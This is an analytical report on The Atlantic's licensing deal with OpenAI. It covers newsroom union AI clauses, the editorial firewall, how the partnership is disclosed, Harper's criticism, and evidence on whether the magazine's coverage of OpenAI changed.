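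The Atlantic's contract may limit the use of AI in journalism more strongly than Ziff Davis's does. Nieman Lab (2024), whose reporter read the Ziff Davis contract, found no specific limits on how the company could use generative AI in the editorial process. The company could use it to draft whole articles, as long as human editors directed and reviewed the work and readers saw a clear label. Ziff Davis also had to discuss any plans for generative AI tools with a subcommittee that included union members. The Guild's summary of the Atlantic contract describes limits on any AI that performs editorial work, but it is hard to know how strict they are without the full text.

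Strike threats may explain some of the difference on layoffs. The Ziff Davis union authorised a walkout on Amazon's Prime Day, when its members' product reviews earn a great deal of money. At New York magazine, 97% of members pledged to walk out if talks failed. At TIME, 94% signed a strike pledge, and the contract that followed barred AI layoffs altogether, the NewsGuild of New York reported in *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026). The Guild's accounts of the Atlantic campaign describe a letter, a petition, leaflets and a rally, but no strike pledge.

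The Atlantic's staff may instead have accepted weaker AI terms in return for higher pay. But staff at The New Republic won some of the strictest AI rules of the five, and their lowest salary was due to rise by about 54%, almost as much as the biggest increase at The Atlantic. The Guild's announcement of The New Republic's deal does not mention a strike threat, so neither explanation fits every case.

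AI clauses have since become common. Schleuss told Axios that NewsGuild members had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions by July 2026. Some members have already used them. Politico, for example, introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and the tools made errors. Its journalists forced management into arbitration, in which a neutral outsider rules on a contract dispute, and management dismantled the tools. The Atlantic's editorial staff might be able to challenge a tool in the same way if their oversight clause is firm enough.

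Licensing deals are harder for a union to influence. TIME's 2026 union contract requires 14 days' notice of new AI technology and creates a subcommittee on its use, which could alert staff to a new newsroom tool. The Guild's summary lists no requirement that management also disclose plans to sell articles to an AI company. Management's failure to disclose such a plan had angered TIME's staff two years earlier. None of the announced terms at the other four publishers gives staff a right to see a licensing contract.

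## Whether the deal affects how The Atlantic covers OpenAI

Staff who have not seen the OpenAI contract cannot check whether it has a clause about coverage. Nobody has produced evidence of one, and most critics worry about less direct ways the payment could influence journalism. Some kinds of influence leave much more evidence than others.

### How a payment could change coverage

The crudest way the deal could affect coverage is if an executive on the business side ordered an editor to drop or soften a story about OpenAI. Such orders often come out eventually, because at least two people know about them, a draft or an email may survive, and a journalist who objects can go to the union or a rival publication.

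Writers can censor themselves without being told to. A writer who knows that OpenAI's money helps pay salaries might cut a harsh paragraph about the company without quite admitting why. Earlier drafts might show the cut, but few people outside the newsroom ever see them.

If nobody assigns a story, there are no drafts to examine, so outsiders can only look for important stories about OpenAI that similar publications pursued and The Atlantic did not. Even these omissions may have an innocent explanation, because a magazine with a small technology team passes up most stories.

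OpenAI could also reward a partner with access to its executives. Interviews and exclusives are public, so this would be easier to spot. But reporters everywhere feel some pressure to stay on good terms with their sources, so a critic would have to show that OpenAI gave its partners more access than it gave other publications.

Readers may also lose trust even if the journalism stays the same. A reader who knows that OpenAI pays the magazine cannot tell whether an article about the company is mild because the facts warrant it or because an editor was cautious. Reader surveys and cancelled subscriptions could partly measure this loss of trust.

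### The editorial firewall

An editorial firewall keeps a publication's business side from deciding what its journalists write. The Atlantic's depends mainly on who reports to whom. Goldberg answers to the board, and Beres told Atlantic readers on the day of the deal that the editorial team does not report to Thompson. He added that "corporate partnerships have no influence on stories, including this one". According to Owens, Thompson has said in several interviews that he gets no warning even when the magazine is about to publish a major story.

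This arrangement protects well against orders about coverage, because Thompson has no authority over the people who would have to carry them out. It does less to prevent self-censorship, because the company that pays the journalists also receives OpenAI's money.

Thompson also told Beres that the magazine would do "nothing" differently in its journalism because of the partnership. It would "publish the same stories, do the same things", he said, and he hoped more people would read them. If the firewall works as described, though, he cannot make that promise for the editors and can only promise not to interfere.

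The firewall is also in tension with the union's demand to see the contract. An editor who does not know what OpenAI pays cannot weigh the payment against a story. But secrecy means that journalists have to take management's word that the contract does not interfere with their work. Publishing the terms would let them check, but it would also show every editor how much money a hostile story might put at risk.

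### How the magazine discloses the partnership

The Atlantic has disclosed the partnership in articles about OpenAI, but the wording has changed. Beres's statement was the first disclosure, and Wong included another in his June 2024 article on ChatGPT's citations for The Atlantic. Almost two years later, The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026), about the company's contract with the Pentagon, included a much shorter one.

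| Date | Subject of the article | Disclosure | Does the article say that OpenAI pays publishers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2024 | The deal itself | The editorial team does not report to Thompson, and partnerships do not influence stories | Yes |
| June 2024 | ChatGPT's citations | The editorial division "operates independently from the business division", which announced the partnership | Yes |
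| March 2026 | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | "OpenAI has a corporate partnership with The Atlantic's business team" | No |

The 2026 line drops the assurance of independence. That may be an improvement, because readers cannot check such an assurance and can draw their own conclusions from the relationship. But "corporate partnership" is vague and could equally describe a conference sponsorship. A reader who had missed the news in 2024 would not learn from it that OpenAI had paid the magazine or trained models on its articles.

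The three articles show that the magazine was still disclosing the partnership well after the initial controversy. But they are a small share of what it has published about OpenAI, so they cannot show that every relevant story includes a disclosure.

### The Harper's cover and Lynn's argument

Harper's Magazine made the harshest outside attack, placing The Atlantic's logo beneath those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple on its October 2024 cover. When many people, including Simon van Zuylen-Wood of New York magazine, asked why, Harper's answered that The Atlantic was now, "in effect, a subsidiary of Apple and a tool of OpenAI".

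The remark about Apple is a jab at Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs. Apple does not own The Atlantic. Harper's supported the remark about OpenAI by writing that the deal gave ChatGPT "unfettered access to mine every word The Atlantic publishes online".

Harper's was roughly right about how much material the deal covers, since Axios had reported that it included both the archive and current articles. But OpenAI's access was restricted. Its permission to train had a time limit, and Bross had told Beres in May that OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or lengthy excerpts in ChatGPT, or closely imitate them. She said that OpenAI's display of the magazine's work "cannot exceed their fair-use rights". This does limit OpenAI, but how much is unclear because courts are still deciding what fair use means.

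Harper's also objected to the deal's description of The Atlantic as "a premium news source within OpenAI". The phrase appears in OpenAI's announcement. It refers to The Atlantic's place in OpenAI's products and does not affect how the magazine's journalists cover the company.

Harper's competes with The Atlantic for readers and writers, which is a reason to discount its rhetoric, but its facts still need checking. A more serious weakness is that its explanation of the cover cites no Atlantic article that went easy on OpenAI.

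The cover shows that a deal can damage trust without changing coverage, because Harper's could use the partnership alone to question The Atlantic's independence. The Atlantic Union had also worried about the magazine's reputation, and in its statement the day after the deal it contrasted management's secrecy with a legacy "built on integrity". Subscriptions have kept growing since the deal, but subscribers can still read the magazine's articles about OpenAI with suspicion.

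Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, made a more careful argument about the effect of payments in the cover story, *The Antitrust Revolution*. When an influential outlet such as The New York Times or News Corp accepts "a lucrative under-the-table payment from Google or Facebook", he wrote, it is hard not to conclude that it "will think twice before joining such a fight". He also expected such a publisher to hold back in its reporting on the company that paid it. Harper's acknowledged that he did not directly discuss The Atlantic.

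His description only partly fits The Atlantic. The magazine announced its deal in a press release, so the payment was not hidden, although the amount remains secret. His point about joining a fight applies better, since Thompson had considered suing OpenAI and took its offer instead. But that was a business decision, and it doesn't show whether the journalists also held back. The magazine's articles since the deal provide some evidence about that.

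### What The Atlantic has published since the deal

The Atlantic was criticising OpenAI before the deal. Beres's essay on the deal linked to an earlier Atlantic article headlined *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*. About a week after the announcement, the magazine published *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*, which described a "months-long revolt from within" the company.

That article appeared a day after 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from other firms published a letter warning that leading AI companies could not be trusted. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that year, told the magazine that the companies were acting in a way that was "really not in the public interest". The article also recounted Vox's reporting that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees who broke a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares that could be worth $millions.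 OpenAI told the magazine that it had released former employees from that promise and would no longer ask for it.

Later that month, in an Atlantic article on ChatGPT's citations, Wong revealed that the magazine's business side had been talking to Perplexity, an AI search company, about possibly receiving a share of Perplexity's advertising revenue. Perplexity's chief business officer had told him about the talks. A spokesperson for The Atlantic said its business leaders were talking to "a number of AI companies", both to explore partnerships and to raise concerns. A newsroom trying not to embarrass its business side would probably have left this out.

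The Atlantic continued to publish criticism of OpenAI in 2025. Its headline *OpenAI Goes MAGA* tied the company to Donald Trump's political movement. In May, Wong (2025) argued in *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* that OpenAI was great at getting what it wanted, whether or not it had to answer to a nonprofit mission.

That same month The Atlantic published an adaptation of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. It drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which quoted it at length. Hao reported that, shortly before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, he was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told three board members that Altman should not be the one to control artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly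 human abilities). The board had also found that Altman had not been open with it about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety procedures.

Hao concluded that OpenAI had become "everything that it said it would not be". The excerpt shows that the editors were willing to publish a damaging investigation of OpenAI. Because Hao wrote the book independently, the excerpt is weaker evidence that they would have paid for such an investigation themselves.

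The magazine's March 2026 story about the Pentagon is better evidence of its own reporting. OpenAI had agreed to supply its technology for classified military work after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, a rival AI company. Altman had promised "red lines" against mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous lethal weapons. The Atlantic obtained his internal memo and asked independent legal experts to examine the parts of the contract that OpenAI had made public.

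The first published passage allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". American law permits much of what most people would call mass surveillance, including the purchase and analysis of bulk data about individuals, so several experts thought the Pentagon could probably use OpenAI's models for it legally. OpenAI then added wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance. Some experts considered this a meaningful change but noted that "intentionally" left room for data the government collects incidentally. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called the revisions "vaporous things that seem good".

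The writer also questioned OpenAI's honesty and included the company's replies. A spokesperson said the Pentagon had agreed not to use the system for domestic surveillance, but she did not answer specific questions about the contract. The story warned that nobody can judge a whole contract from excerpts, because one section may cancel a restriction in another. That warning applies equally to the magazine's own deal with OpenAI.

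### What the critical stories can prove

This record is hard to reconcile with a standing order to go easy on OpenAI. The magazine accused the company of greed, evasion and dishonesty while OpenAI was its paying partner. None of the union complaints reported in 2024 was about management stopping or softening a story, although the union was looking for ways to pressure management and would have had strong reason to publicise such a case.

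Subtler effects are much harder to rule out. Many of these articles covered events that other outlets were also reporting, such as the employees' letter and the Pentagon contract, so ignoring them would have been conspicuous. A damaging story that only The Atlantic knew about would be a better test, because editors could drop it quietly, but outsiders hear about such a story only if it runs. If editors pursued nine out of ten good ideas about OpenAI and dropped the tenth because of the deal, readers would see nine tough articles and have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

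Researchers could look for an effect by comparing The Atlantic's coverage of OpenAI before and after May 2024 with its coverage, over the same period, of AI companies that do not pay it. They would have to allow for how much news each company made. The New York Times would be a poor benchmark because it is suing OpenAI and so has its own conflict of interest.

Recent hiring suggests that the magazine is not pulling back from covering OpenAI. Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic*, reported that Goldberg and his executive editor, Adrienne LaFrance, had recruited Kevin Roose from The New York Times as a contributing writer. Mike Isaac, the Times's leading technology reporter for 12 years, was due to start as a staff writer in December, according to Editor and Publisher's *The Atlantic announces Mike Isaac as staff writer* (2026). A magazine that wanted to avoid the company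 would be unlikely to hire both, though it is too early to judge what they will write about it.

### The dispute over Thompson's podcast

Access to OpenAI's executives also became a sore point because of Thompson's podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. The show grew out of his daily LinkedIn videos, and in it he interviews technology leaders. Tani (2026), in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reported for Semafor on 4 October that the show had caused friction at the magazine.

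The podcast's guests have included Altman. Staff complained that Thompson's bookings were "intentionally or not, undercutting the newsroom's own efforts", according to Semafor's report, as quoted by Owens. Four people familiar with the situation told Semafor that the podcast was a particular source of friction between Thompson and Goldberg.

In the passages Owens quoted, staff complained about competition for guests, and nobody linked the dispute to the OpenAI deal. The overlap is still awkward, because Thompson struck the deal with OpenAI and then interviewed its chief executive, Altman, on his own show. If Altman can reach people interested in AI that way, he has less reason to take harder questions from an Atlantic reporter. But a critic would need evidence that Altman had turned such a reporter down to show that this had happened, and Owens reported none.

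Owens found the podcast "pretty harmless". He pointed out that Thompson explains at the start of each episode that he works separately from the newsroom, and that the sponsorship money goes back into the company. Those points are a good answer to anyone who suspects Thompson of posing as an Atlantic reporter or profiting personally, but they do not address the complaint about guests, since Altman can give only so many interviews.

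In 2025, the magazine also ran an excerpt from Thompson's memoir about running. The excerpt had nothing to do with OpenAI, but it shows that the company's business and editorial sides are not completely separate. The firewall keeps Thompson from directing the newsroom, but it gives Goldberg no obvious authority over Thompson's podcast, so the board may have to settle the dispute over who gets to invite Altman.
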